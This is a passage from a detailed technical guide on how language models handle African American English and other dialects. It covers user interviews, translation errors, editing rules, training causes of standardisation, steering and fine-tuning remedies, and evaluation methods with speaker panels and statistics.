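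Participants described tools that kept correcting words they meant to use. A systems administrator said that when she used slang, autocorrect would "just change everything" until the message made no sense. A man said software marked his middle name as a spelling mistake. Several people hated the red line under Black names, and one woman said it made her self-conscious about words she knew were right. Another participant had repeatedly rejected her phone's corrections, hoping to train it, but it kept making them. She wanted it to "just let me type how I type".

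Many of them also valued the same tools at work, where they used them for emails to colleagues and business contacts. One thought the tools could help a job applicant get considered. The same person may want her slang left alone in one message and a polished email an hour later, and the tool can tell which she wants only from her request and whom she is writing to.

The researchers then watched each participant use the tools. Participants had three minutes to write a piece of gossip as if texting their best friend, without fixing mistakes. The interviewer pasted the text into ChatGPT and told it to add ten sentences in the same "tone and vernacular".

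In one printed example, ChatGPT used heavier dialect than the participant did. Her draft is full of texting style, such as "lil", "sus" and "buttttttttt", but it contains no "ain't", and she keeps "is" where AAE would let her drop it. In continuing the draft, ChatGPT used "ain't" three times, offered to give her friend "the 411" and advised everyone to "stay woke". The grammar is mostly good, down to the word order of "like ain't nothing happened", but it doesn't match how she had written.

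Reactions to such continuations varied. One woman gave ChatGPT "an A for effort". Another said it seemed to draw on 1970s films with Black characters, and she found it "almost disrespectful" that it had continued her words at all. The interviewer, not the woman, had requested the continuation, so she was partly objecting to an imitation she never wanted. Two other participants thought the tools should be able to use AAE.

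Basoah and colleagues found these 13 people largely through the first author's social networks, and most had degrees, so the interviews can't show how common each complaint is among Black Americans. They are still useful to a developer because several of the complaints, such as the flagged names and the forgotten corrections, describe plain defects.

This also affects people other than Black Americans. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and others in which AI writing suggestions moved Indian participants' writing toward Western styles. Autocomplete is especially likely to do this because the writer doesn't have to ask for a rewrite. She accepts one convenient phrase after another, and the finished message sounds a little less like her.

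### Meaning lost on the way to the standard

A user may want a standard English version of her writing. Models write fluent standard English, but they may misunderstand the original. In *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023) collected AAE from tweets, two kinds of Reddit post, interviews, hip-hop lyrics and focus groups on grief in Harlem. Four AAE speakers rewrote the texts in standard English, trying to keep the meaning and tone. They kept 346 of the 372 texts, dropping those they thought had no standard equivalent.

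Models then translated texts from AAE into the standard and from the standard into AAE. The four annotators rated the translations, except those of texts they had rewritten themselves. The standard versions generally sounded more human and fitted their variety better than the AAE versions, but they preserved meaning and tone less well. A reader who sees only the standard version would have no reason to suspect this loss, because the text reads well.

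The mistakes were mostly not in the features that outsiders associate with AAE. The models seemed to interpret "ain't", double negatives and habitual "be" correctly. They had more trouble with words that look like standard English and mean something else:

| Original | AAE speaker's standard version | Model's standard version |
|---|---|---|
| "he faded" | "he's high" | "he faded" (Flan-T5) |
| "It used to be broken controllers" | "There used to be broken controllers" | "It used to be that controllers would break" (GPT-4) |
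| "been wilding since a juvi" | "I was wild since I was a juvenile" | "behaving recklessly since my time in juvenile detention" (ChatGPT) |

ChatGPT's reading of "juvi" as a detention centre is understandable, since the word often means that. But it gives the speaker a criminal record that the annotator didn't see in the sentence. In a personal statement or a message to a landlord, a mistake like that could seriously harm the writer.

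The models also removed more offensive words when translating into the standard dialect than out of it. This explains some of the lost tone but not all of it, because texts with no offensive words also lost some meaning and tone. In one case, the speaker referred to himself with a form of the N-word. GPT-4 deleted the word and misread it as referring to someone else, so its translation no longer mentioned the speaker.

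Translation into AAE had the opposite fault. One tweet begins "Since Red gone, my head gone", in ordinary spelling. Given the annotator's standard English version, ChatGPT wrote "Since Red ain't around, my head ain't right", using "ain't" in both places where the speaker had left out the copula. It also added that something was "keepin' me going", which the original doesn't say.

Deas and colleagues deliberately chose texts with a lot of AAE, so ordinary messages should cause fewer errors, and companies have since replaced all of these models. This kind of error is still worth checking for, because it is hard to notice in fluent output from any model.

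### Rules for an editor

A model editing a user's writing should keep her dialect unless she asks to change it. A request to shorten a message or check it for mistakes is not a request to put it in standard English. Suppose she asks a model to shorten this message to her cousin: "Hey I know you busy but I got to ask you something, the landlord don't be fixing nothing and the heat been out since Sunday, can me and the kids stay with you Satruday". The model could return: "I know you busy, but the landlord don't be fixing nothing and the heat been out since Sunday. Can me and the kids stay with you Saturday?"

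The model has corrected "Satruday" and added some punctuation. It has kept the missing copula in "you busy", the habitual "be", the negative concord and "been". It hasn't added any dialect features she didn't use.

A real error is something the writer would change if she noticed it. The gossip text from the interviews contains both errors and deliberate spellings. In "Did not last tath long", "tath" is a typing slip, and the writer would surely want "that". But she chose "lil" and "sus", and the nine t's in her "but" are deliberate too. If the model can't tell whether something is a slip, it should leave the text as it is and ask only if the answer affects the meaning. A name is not an error just because a dictionary lacks it, but if the user spells her cousin's name two different ways, the model can point that out.

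Autocomplete and autocorrect have to follow these rules without a conversation with the user. With her permission, the software should learn from what she has typed before, and it should not repeat a correction she has rejected. If it has no good prediction in her own style, it should show nothing. She may have to type a few more characters, but offering a standard ending after every dialect beginning would keep pushing her toward the standard dialect.

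The model should treat a standard English version as optional and mention it only when the intended reader gives it a reason to. A text to a cousin doesn't call for one. If the user says the same message is going to the housing office, the model can add one line: "I can also write a version in standard English for the office." It should keep the user's original beside the new version so the user can compare them and choose either.

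How a model labels the version it offers also matters. One participant in the interviews suggested a "writer's mode" and an "academic mode" for writing tools, then withdrew the idea because it still treated standard English as the academic kind. A model can avoid this by naming the intended reader, as in "for the housing office", which describes the version's purpose without implying, as "corrected" would, that the user's own version was wrong.

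The standard version could read, "My landlord never makes repairs, and the heat has been out since Sunday." This keeps her facts and bluntness. The model shouldn't write that she is "struggling", because she didn't say that, or soften "never" to "sometimes", because "don't be fixing nothing" describes what the landlord regularly fails to do. If the meaning of a word could change the facts, the model should ask her about it before she sends anything. For "juvi", it could ask, "Do you mean when you were young, or when you were in detention?"

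## Training and prompting models to write dialect better

A developer can put all of these rules into a prompt and still get standard English, because the model's training favors it. If the model learned the dialect and then learned not to use it, a small change may be enough to fix this, but no prompt will work if the model never learned the dialect.

### Where the pull to the standard comes from

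Companies build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns to favour the better of two answers.

Pretraining data contains little dialect. *DialectLLM* describes the available dialect text as often narrow in subject and exaggerated in form, so a model can pick up stereotypes along with the grammar. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) measured how well nine pretrained models predicted the same reasoning questions in standard English and in African American English (AAE). All nine predicted the AAE versions less well, on average giving each piece of AAE text a probability about 1.75 times lower.

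Yang also compared gradients, the adjustments that training on a text would make to a model's parameters. The gradients for a question and its AAE version had an average similarity of 0.35, where 1 means they point the same way. For two unrelated questions in standard English, the average was 0.57. This may be because a gradient depends on the exact words the model has to predict, and the standard questions probably share a lot of formal phrasing. Still, the result suggests that what a model learns from standard text may carry over poorly to AAE.

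The tokenizer, which splits text into pieces before the model reads it, may be one reason models handle dialect worse than standard English. It tends to keep common standard words whole and break up dialect spellings. Yang made nine chatbots read the questions letter by letter instead. The accuracy gap between AAE and standard English grew for five and shrank for four, so replacing the tokenizer in a finished model does not fix the problem. But the models had been trained on text split in the usual way, so the tokenizer may have done harm during training.

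Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, followed ten open models through their published training stages. They gave each model 287 requests in several varieties of English, each with a "twin" in standard English that had the same content. Their main measure is a convergence ratio:

convergence = (dialect in replies to the dialect requests − dialect in replies to the twins) / (dialect in the dialect requests − dialect in the twins)

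Suppose the dialect requests use dialect features in 40 percent of the places where they could occur, and the twins use none. If the replies to the dialect requests use them in 2 percent of such places and the replies to the twins use none, convergence is 0.02 / 0.40 = 0.05. Convergence would be 1 if the replies differed as much as the requests do. The count ignores runs of four or more words copied from the request, so a model can't raise its score by repeating the user.

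The table gives the results for OLMo-2-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Stage | British spelling | AAE | Singlish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.055 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.120 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| After preference training | 0.058 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| After final reinforcement learning | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

The pretrained model reflected little AAE, and training it to imitate example answers removed nearly all of that. The size of this drop is uncertain because a pretrained model's behaviour depends heavily on how the prompt is laid out. When the researchers formatted the conversation as a transcript, the pretrained model's AAE score was 0.001 even before that training. The end result is much more certain, because AAE convergence was close to zero in every finished model they tested.

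Five commercial chatbots from October 2026, including GPT-5.3-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored at most 0.009 for African American English but between 0.116 and 0.502 for Nigerian Pidgin. They do, then, answer Pidgin partly in Pidgin, so training does not inevitably give models a strong pull toward standard English.

### What preference training rewards

In preference training, many companies use a reward model, a separate model that learns from human choices to score answers. They then use its scores to train the chatbot. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used rules to translate the prompts and answers into AAE and checked whether the models still scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12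 of the 17 models.

Some of the errors concerned safety. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, one reward model scored the refusal higher, but when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to the answer that supplied a number.

All 17 reward models also scored a standard English reply to an AAE prompt higher than an AAE reply, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. A chatbot trained on such scores will learn to answer AAE in standard English. But the AAE replies came from a program, and AAE speakers had rated one of its two sets of rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The AAE replies may have scored lower partly because the writing was awkward.

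The results for human-written AAE support that suspicion. Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 such texts, mostly tweets, against standard versions. Six reward models preferred the standard versions, nine preferred the AAE, and two had no clear preference. Because the texts were not answers to prompts, the test is weak evidence about chatbot replies, but it does rule out a simple bias against AAE wherever it appears. Yang changed only the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same. Reward models tended to favor the standard version on algorithm questions and slightly favored AAE on logic and planning. A developer should therefore test a reward model on the kind of reply the chatbot will write.

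The models that Kou and colleagues followed were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). Instead of using a separate reward model, DPO trains the chatbot directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Kou and colleagues searched the prompts in three sets of these pairs for features of AAE and Singlish. At most 0.81 percent of the prompts were flagged, many of them wrongly. Where a prompt did contain AAE, the preferred and rejected answers had about the same amount of it. The pairs seem never to have rewarded dialect, rather than punishing it.

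The DPO step still treated varieties slightly differently. The researchers measured how much it changed the probability of each reply in pairs that differed only in dialect features. After they adjusted for length and for how likely each reply already was, the step favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish in all ten models, but only by about 2 percent per piece of text. Prestige may not be the reason, because the comparison also sets spelling against grammar and particles like "lah".

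Training suppresses a model's ability to write AAE more than it removes it. When the prompt named AAE, OLMo-2-7B used AAE features at 57 percent of the rate in real AAE tweets, compared with 1 percent by default. These figures measure how often the features appear, not how good the writing is, but they mean that low-effort remedies can build on an ability the model already has.

### Prompting

Just telling a model to imitate the user is the easiest remedy and one of the worst. It made GPT-3.5's replies more stereotyped and hardly affected OLMo-2-7B, where "Match the user's style and register" raised AAE convergence from 0.001 to 0.003. Telling OLMo-2-7B that it was an assistant from the African American community raised convergence to 0.008. The same model responded strongly when the prompt named the dialect, so developers should name it instead of referring only to the user's "style".

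Worked examples help more than a general instruction. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested both on six open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters. The models read the first part of a tweet in AAE and chose between an AAE and a standard continuation. Telling them to treat the two dialects as equivalent raised the share of AAE choices by 2 to 6 percentage points, while giving them four worked examples raised it by 5 to 10. The instruction asked for equal treatment rather than imitation, so the study didn't directly test an instruction like "write like the user". The models also only had to choose a continuation, which is easier than writing one.

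Examples can't guarantee restraint, since models that had seen real AAE still wrote text that readers found more typically Black than real speech. The kind of example probably matters. Tweets and interviews teach a model how people talk to their friends, whereas an assistant needs examples of an assistant's replies. For a user who has asked for AAE, a developer could write:

"Reply in African American English, as an assistant and not as the user. Use ordinary spelling. Use one or two grammatical features where their meaning fits, and no slang the user hasn't used. Keep every fact, number and warning."

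Three or four replies by AAE speakers should follow. At least one should have no distinctive AAE features, so that the model doesn't learn to put dialect in every sentence. No study has tested this combination.

### Activation steering

Each layer of a model represents text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Activation steering adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations in some layers while the model runs, which shifts its behaviour without retraining. It requires access to the model's internals, so it is an option for open models and for companies that run their own.

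*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* measured models' bias toward standard English, then used steering to counter it. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash translate 17,479 AAE tweets into standard English and split both versions of each tweet in two. After the AAE opening "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Every model's preference for standard English was strongest for sentences with negative concord.

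To find the direction in which to steer, the researchers ran 7,000 pairs of tweets through a model and recorded the activations h at each layer l. They averaged the difference between the AAE and standard versions and scaled it to length 1:

v(l) = average of [h(l, AAE) − h(l, standard)] / length of that average

They then chose four layers. To do this, they scrambled the AAE features in the model's input and restored one layer at a time, looking for the layers that did most to bring back the preference for the AAE continuation. When the model runs, each chosen layer becomes:

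new h(l) = h(l) + β × w(l) × v(l)

Here β is the overall strength and w(l) is the layer's share of it, so the four shares add up to 1. A real layer has thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the average difference is (3, 4), its length is 5 and v is (0.6, 0.8). With β = 0.6 and w = 0.5, the model adds (0.18, 0.24) to that layer at every step.

Steering made the models choose the AAE continuation of AAE tweets more often, raising the share by 18 to 24 percentage points, to between 50 and 66 percent. Fine-tuning with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small add-on to the model, raised it by 6 to 12 points. After standard text, the steered models chose the standard continuation nearly as often as they did without steering.

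These percentages depend on where the researchers cut the sentences. When they cut every tweet in the middle, Phi-4 chose the AAE continuation 60 percent of the time without steering, compared with 40 percent when they cut the tweets by their own method. They attribute the difference to continuations that no longer fit the text before the cut. A steadier measure, based on the probabilities the models assigned to each continuation, fell by only 7 to 21 percent under steering. Steering still beat the other methods on both measures, but it reduced the bias much less than the first figures suggest.

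Steering had mostly small side effects at the chosen strengths. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics changed by at most 2.5 points. Five models became less than 5 percent worse at predicting standard text, but Phi-3 became 19 percent worse. Too much steering did more damage, and at full strength Phi-4 chose the standard continuation after standard text only 68 percent of the time, down from 89 percent.

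The researchers also had models write continuations for 200 AAE openings, and three AAE speakers compared the results without knowing which were steered. They judged the steered continuation a better match for the writer's dialect in 73 percent of cases and the unsteered one in 10 percent. They flagged 5 percent of the steered continuations as exaggerated and 35 percent of the unsteered ones. This is the best evidence that reducing standardization doesn't have to increase caricature. But all three speakers belonged to the research team, so someone outside it should repeat the comparison.

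The direction may also capture more than dialect. One of the tweets reads "My Fone Kno Me So Well", and its translation has ordinary spelling and capitals. The average difference over thousands of such pairs includes the difference between a tweet and edited prose, so steering with it could make a reply sloppier as well as more like AAE. That would do little harm in a tool that completes a user's own posts, which the experiment resembled, but it could be embarrassing in an answer about medicine.

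The method may extend to other languages. The same paper cites a July 2026 study by Elozeiri and others that steered models toward particular Arabic dialects, but it did not measure bias against their speakers. For Arabic, a developer would need a separate direction for each dialect, because nobody speaks an average of Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic.

### Fine-tuning on dialect data

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it costs more than prompting and is harder to undo. *DialectLLM* fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B, on about 365,000 examples from its conversations in nine national varieties. The examples had the same multiple-choice format as its benchmark's two tasks, naming a variety and choosing a reply.

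The models learned quickly. Qwen3-8B picked the right reply to a single message 47 percent of the time after training on 1.2 percent of the examples, and 93 percent of the time after training on 10 percent. Training it to choose replies also made it 16 to 20 percentage points better at naming varieties, but training it to name varieties made it about 11 points worse at choosing replies. The researchers suggest that a model can name a variety by spotting one telltale word, while choosing between similar replies requires closer attention. A developer who can do only one kind of training should train the model to choose replies.

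A model's success on questions made by the same system could reflect that system's habits more than real dialects, so the researchers also tested Qwen3-8B on passages from the International Corpus of English, a collection of real speech and writing. They removed passages with obvious clues such as "Sydney". Fine-tuning raised accuracy across six varieties from 38.9 to 58.3 percent, with nine answers to choose from. The model had learned something about real English, but it still misidentified about four passages in ten. The test also measured only recognition. Models can recognise AAE well but hardly use it, so the result does not show that the fine-tuned model would write better Irish or Nigerian English.

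Kou and colleagues came closer to testing writing. They fine-tuned a small model, OLMo-2-1B, on replies in the user's dialect and then gave it preference training on pairs of standard replies. Its dialect convergence did not change, and its score on an instruction-following test fell by 5.9 points. This was a single training run, and the preference training may have erased what the fine-tuning taught. A developer who fine-tunes on good dialect replies and then runs the usual preference training could also lose the benefit.

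### Calibrated preference pairs

Kou and colleagues tried to fix preference training in OLMo-2-1B by adding AAE and Singlish pairs, in which the dialect reply was preferred, to 120,000 ordinary pairs. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 made no clear difference. Adding 60,000, a third of the total, raised convergence, but the model also put dialect into replies to people who had written in standard English. The added pairs had trained it to treat more dialect as better, and in the four training runs its Singlish replies used between 1 and 9 times as many of the trained features as the user had.

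Calibrated accommodation pairs are meant to teach it when to stop. The method begins with the model's own reply to the standard version of a request. A program makes two dialect versions of that reply, one with about as many features as the user's message and one with features in every sentence. The training data then contain three kinds of pair:

- For a dialect user, the matched reply beats the standard one. Half of the pairs are of this kind.
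- For a dialect user, the matched reply beats the one with features in every sentence.
- For a user of standard English, the standard reply beats the one with features in every sentence.

"Calibrated" means that the preferred reply is meant to match the user's density of dialect features and never exceeds it by more than 25 percent. The term describes the training pairs, not the finished model. Even in the pairs, only 39 percent of the matched replies came within 25 percent of the user's density, because many had too few suitable sentences.

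The table compares the trained models. The first row counts only features that the researchers left out of the training pairs, so a model couldn't score by repeating features it was trained on.

| OLMo-2-1B | Standard pairs only | Dialect always wins | Calibrated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence on unpractised features | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.176 |
| AAE density, as a share of the user's | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
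| Singlish density, as a share of the user's | 0.00 | 2.59 | 0.79 |
| Dialect features per 100 words for standard users | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| The same, after a request for standard English | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Instructions followed | 58.4% | 58.0% | 60.4% |

The calibrated pairs stopped the model from imposing dialect on users of standard English and from overdoing Singlish. The fourfold advantage in the first row is misleading because the two sets of dialect pairs came from different versions of the program. When the researchers rebuilt the simpler pairs with the newer version, convergence rose about as much as it had with the calibrated pairs, but the replies used Singlish ten times as densely as the user did.

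Surprisingly, the model hardly used dialect with anyone when trained without the pairs for standard users. Those pairs may teach it that the right reply depends on who is asking. When it was trained without the pairs against overdone dialect, convergence more than tripled, but the model kept using dialect heavily after users asked for standard English.

The method is not ready to use. It met two of the five criteria the researchers set in advance. AAE replies used dialect features far less densely than the user did. The worst failure was that the model still used some dialect after a plain request for standard English. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the method raised convergence by only 0.017, below the researchers' minimum of 0.02. No speakers of the dialects judged whether the replies sounded right or said whether they wanted them. Kou and colleagues leave it to speakers to decide when a model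 should use their dialect.

### One set of pairs, worked by hand

A developer can keep calibration but reward dialect only when the user asks for it. Suppose an AAE speaker writes: "My sister keep asking me to take her to the movies, but they ain't giving us no free tickets at work this month. What should I tell her? Say it how I talk." Here are three possible replies.

| Reply | Label | Reason |
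|---|---|---|
| "Tell her your job isn't giving out any free tickets this month. You could have a movie night at home instead." | Rejected | The advice is fine, but the user asked for her own variety and this ignores her. |
| "Tell her yo job ain't givin' out no free tickets dis month, ya dig? Y'all be having a movie night at home instead." | Rejected | The respellings and the slang are not hers, and "be" turns a suggestion into a claim about what the sisters regularly do. |
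| "Tell her your job ain't giving out no free tickets this month. You could have a movie night at home instead." | Preferred | It answers in her variety, in ordinary spelling, and with about as much dialect as she used. |

Her message has three dialect features in 33 words, or about 9.1 per 100. They are "keep" without "-s", "ain't", and the negative concord in "ain't giving us no". The preferred reply has two in 21 words, or about 9.5 per 100. This is 1.05 times her density, within the limit of 1.25. All three replies give the same advice, so the model can't learn to prefer one for being more helpful.

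These replies make two training pairs, with the third reply marked as better than the other one in each pair. The developer should also add pairs that teach the model when not to use dialect. If the same message arrives without "Say it how I talk", the standard English reply should be the preferred one, because most AAE speakers in the studies preferred an assistant that used standard English. It should also be preferred if she writes "Answer in standard English", the request that the calibrated model sometimes failed to follow. AAE speakers should write or approve the preferred replies, since a program that only counts features could accept the misplaced "be".

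## Testing dialect writing with speakers and counts

Kou and colleagues' calibrated model kept using dialect after a request for standard English, which they discovered only because their tests included that request. Before releasing a model, a developer needs prompts that provoke each likely failure, counts of dialect features, and a panel of dialect speakers.

### The prompts

Suppose the dialect is African American English (AAE). The developer collects about 300 everyday requests from AAE speakers and pairs each with a standard English version. For example, "my brakes be squeaking in the morning then they stop, is that safe?" might be paired with "My brakes usually squeak in the morning and then stop. Is that safe?"

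Kou and colleagues also wrote an informal standard English version of each request, which is worth copying. If the model gives the dialect writer a shorter or chattier answer than the twin gets, the informal version helps show whether the model is reacting to dialect or to casual writing.

The two versions have to mean the same thing. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, six models assigned a different sentiment to the AAE and standard versions of a tweet in 15 to 53 percent of pairs, but the translation could have caused some of those differences. So the researchers translated the standard versions back into AAE and added a stricter measure that counted only tweets whose label was unchanged after the round trip. With 300 requests, it is simpler to have speakers read both versions and drop any pair that differs in meaning.

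The model then answers several kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | What a good reply does |
|---|---|
| The dialect message alone | Gives the same help as the twin gets, in the variety that the developer's policy calls for |
| The message plus "say it how I talk" | Uses the dialect and keeps every fact |
| The message plus "answer in standard English" | Contains no dialect |
| A dialect text to shorten or proofread | Fixes slips and leaves the dialect alone |
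| The standard twin | Contains no dialect, and serves as the baseline for depth and tone |

To compare depth, the developer lists what a good answer should contain before seeing any replies. For the brakes, the list might say that overnight damp often causes a light film of rust, that the noise should go after a few stops, and that grinding or constant squealing needs a mechanic. Graders then count how many of these points each reply contains, without knowing which version of the request the model received. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark for Saudi Arabic, also fixes its criteria in advance and requires graders to quote the reply to support every judgement. Having to quote the reply makes it harder for a grader to excuse a thin answer because it sounds friendly.

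Graders should also note differences in tone, such as praise for asking or a joke that only the dialect writer received. One such difference proves little, because a model's answers vary between attempts. Kou and colleagues sampled six replies to each request for this reason.

### What to count

Feature retention works best for testing edits, which should keep nearly all of the user's dialect features. It is less informative for ordinary replies, because a model can raise its score just by repeating the user's words.

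Feature density depends on what the count is divided by. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy counted features per 10,000 sentences. The sizes of their collections imply that Llama 3's interview sentences averaged about 73 characters and the human ones about 60. Longer sentences have more room for dialect features, so the comparison probably understates how rarely Llama used most of them.

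Kou and colleagues divided by opportunities instead:

density = dialect forms used / (dialect forms used + places where the standard form appeared instead)

In "She at work, but he is home and they are asleep", the speaker could have dropped the copula three times and did so once, so the density is 1/3. Measuring density this way is fairer to short replies, but some replies have almost no places where the feature could occur. For spelling, Singlish and Nigerian Pidgin, the researchers had to count features per 100 words.

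The density of dialect features in a model's writing should also be compared with their density in similar human text. Interviews are a reasonable comparison for a character's dialogue, and tweets for a social media post. Neither shows how an AAE speaker would explain squeaky brakes to a stranger, so the developer should pay speakers to answer some of the test requests.

Self-BLEU measures how repetitive a model's outputs are, and a higher score means less variety. BLEU, a score from machine translation, is based on how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in reference texts. For Self-BLEU, the references are the model's other attempts at the same task. For example, a model might reply "call your landlord today", "call your landlord now" and "write to the council". Two of the three word pairs in the first reply occur in another reply, as do two of three in the second and none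 in the third. The average is 4/9, or 0.44. The real measure combines sequences of several lengths.

De Timmerman and colleagues compared the 50 continuations of each conversation. Overlap averaged 0.84 for GPT-4.1 mini, 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, and 0.71 for Gemini without reasoning. Some overlap was unavoidable because all 50 continuations followed the same summary of what the speaker would say. The comparison also has no human figure, since each person said the turn only once.

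A developer can use the twins as a baseline. If a model's stories about dialect speakers repeat each other more than its stories about standard speakers do, it probably has a stock character. Self-BLEU would still miss some stock characters, so someone has to read the stories together. For example, "basketball got me out" and "the army was my escape" share no words but tell much the same story.

### Why readers and counts disagree

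Readers may find a text heavy in dialect even though its grammatical features are rarer than in real speech. Consider two made-up sentences:

- "Dis movie wuz straight fire, ya heard?"
- "She at work, but she don't be there long."

A program that counts AAE grammar finds no features in the first sentence and three in the second: the missing "is", "don't" for "doesn't", and the habitual "be". Many readers would still say the first is in heavier dialect, because they notice respelling and slang.

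Readers also notice some grammatical features more than others. In its tweets, Llama 3 overused "ain't" and underused habitual "be". A reader who mostly notices "ain't" would say that Llama overdoes the dialect, even though a count of habitual "be" would suggest the opposite. A combined count would hide both faults, so a developer should report separate counts for each feature, and for respellings and slang.

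### How sure a count can be

At least one of five AAE features appeared in 14 of the 100 human turns that De Timmerman and colleagues used for comparison. The highest rate for any model was GPT-4.1 mini's 7.5 percent. A Wilson interval shows which true rates are compatible with a sample:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With p = 0.14 and n = 100, the interval is (0.1592 ± 0.0707) / 1.0384, or 8.5 to 22.1 percent. The model's rate of 7.5 percent is just below this range.

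The model's rate is uncertain too. It comes from 5,000 turns, which would give an interval of 6.8 to 8.3 percent if they were independent. But they are 50 attempts at each of 100 conversations, and the dialect came in bursts. The effective sample size is therefore smaller:

effective size = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of turns, m is the number of attempts per conversation, and ρ is how similar attempts at the same conversation are, from 0 to 1. If ρ were 0.2, the 5,000 turns would give about as much information as 460 independent ones, and the model's interval would widen to 5.4–10.3 percent. Newcombe's method, which Dunlap and McCoy used for their comparisons, combines the two Wilson intervals into one for the difference. It gives an interval of 0.4 to 15 percentage points for the human lead.

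The counting program may also exaggerate the gap, because its makers trained it on CORAAL, the source of the human turns. It found 70 percent of the real cases in the detection task, and it may miss a larger share of features in a model's writing than in those interviews.

Generating more model text would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 human turns. If the true rates were 14 and 7.5 percent, about 350 independent turns on each side would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the human rate were 11 percent, it would take nearly 1,100 on each side. A sensible plan is therefore to use about 1,000 human turns and 1,000 model turns, with one model turn per conversation. A human rate of 14 percent would then have an interval of 12.0 to 16.3 percent. The 48 interviews the researchers drew on contain 16,535 turns, which is enough material. But adding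 speakers would help more than adding turns, because turns by the same speaker resemble each other.

### Ratings and behaviour

Speakers of the dialect have to rate whether a reply is insulting or useful, because counts can't measure either. Each quality needs its own scale, since a reply can be warm and condescending at once.

| Scale | Question for the speaker | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
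| Authenticity | Could someone you know have written this? | Exaggerated text may score higher than real speech |
| Mockery | Does this make fun of people who talk this way? | Stereotypes that flatter |
| Condescension | Does this treat the writer as less able? | A polite answer that leaves out what the twin's answer included |
| Usefulness | Would this solve the writer's problem? | Confident advice that is wrong |

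The panel should rate some human-written replies without knowing which ones people wrote. The target for authenticity is the score those replies get, not the top of the scale. The panel should also answer, as a separate question, whether they would want the reply from an assistant.

Users' actions after a reply are harder to distort than their comments about it. A developer can record whether users accept an answer, ask again in standard English, or switch the dialect off. For an editing tool, the most informative measure may be how many of its changes the writer undoes. But people also rely on condescending answers when they need the information, and an accepted answer can still be wrong.

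Behavioural effects can also be small. In the video experiment by Basoah and colleagues, AAE speakers relied on the standard agent only 0.12 standard deviations more. Reliably detecting a difference of that size takes roughly 550 people who each try both versions. A panel of 20 would probably miss it, so finding no difference with a panel that small doesn't prove that the dialect has no effect.

### Choosing the panel

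Raters should at least speak the dialect, and researchers check this with varying care. *DiaLLM* used two native or near-native speakers per dialect, chosen by their self-reported familiarity with it. *DialectLLM* told its raters to judge how people in their country generally use English, not how they use it themselves. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), which covers native-like writing in 47 language varieties, recruited speakers from the relevant region and used screening tests to remove unreliable ones.

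For AAE, 30 raters would allow a reasonable spread of speakers, with five reading each reply. They should come from several regions, including the Deep South, and from at least three generations, and not all of them should be graduates or work in technology. A reply that a student in Oakland finds natural may sound absurd to a grandmother in Georgia. The developer should pay them by the hour, at the rate for skilled language work, because payment per item rewards haste. Raters also need time to explain their scores, because a comment like "my uncle might say this, but a pharmacist wouldn't" helps a developer more than a 3 out of 5.

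Disagreement within the panel is often real information about the dialect. Three people assessed each feature for *DialectLLM*, and in 82 percent of cases all three agreed on whether it exists. Some of their comments placed a feature in one area, such as Dublin, and a majority vote would discard that detail. Whitehouse and colleagues gave raters detailed criteria and expert feedback, and got much closer agreement on their five-point ratings. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Such training makes scores more consistent, but it can also teach raters to overlook things that would otherwise have bothered them.

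Agreement statistics are easy to misread when a problem is rare. Suppose two raters check 100 replies for mockery. Both pass 94, and each flags three that the other passed. They agree 94 percent of the time, yet Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is −0.03, which is worse than chance. Raters who each answer "no" 97 percent of the time would agree on about 94 percent of replies by chance. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* avoided this problem by reporting Gwet's AC1, which adjusts for chance differently and would be 0.94 here. But that score doesn't show that the two raters never agreed on a case of mockery. The developer should read all six flagged replies and ask the raters why they flagged them.

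Average ratings can hide the worst replies. Suppose raters score each reply from 1 (no mockery) to 5 (open mockery). If one model gets 80 ones and 20 twos, and another gets 95 ones and 5 fives, both average 1.2, but the second openly mocks the user in one of every 20 replies. A test report should therefore give the share of replies with any severe rating and print the worst replies.

A small test can also miss a fault entirely. If none of n replies shows the fault, we can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. After 100 replies with no mockery, as many as 3 percent of the model's replies could still be mocking. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 replies with no mockery.

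### Language models as judges

Panels are slow and expensive, so many researchers have a language model grade the replies. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes studies that never checked the model's grading in the language they were testing. One study used GPT-4 to grade Arabic but relied on evidence that it agreed with people on an English test.

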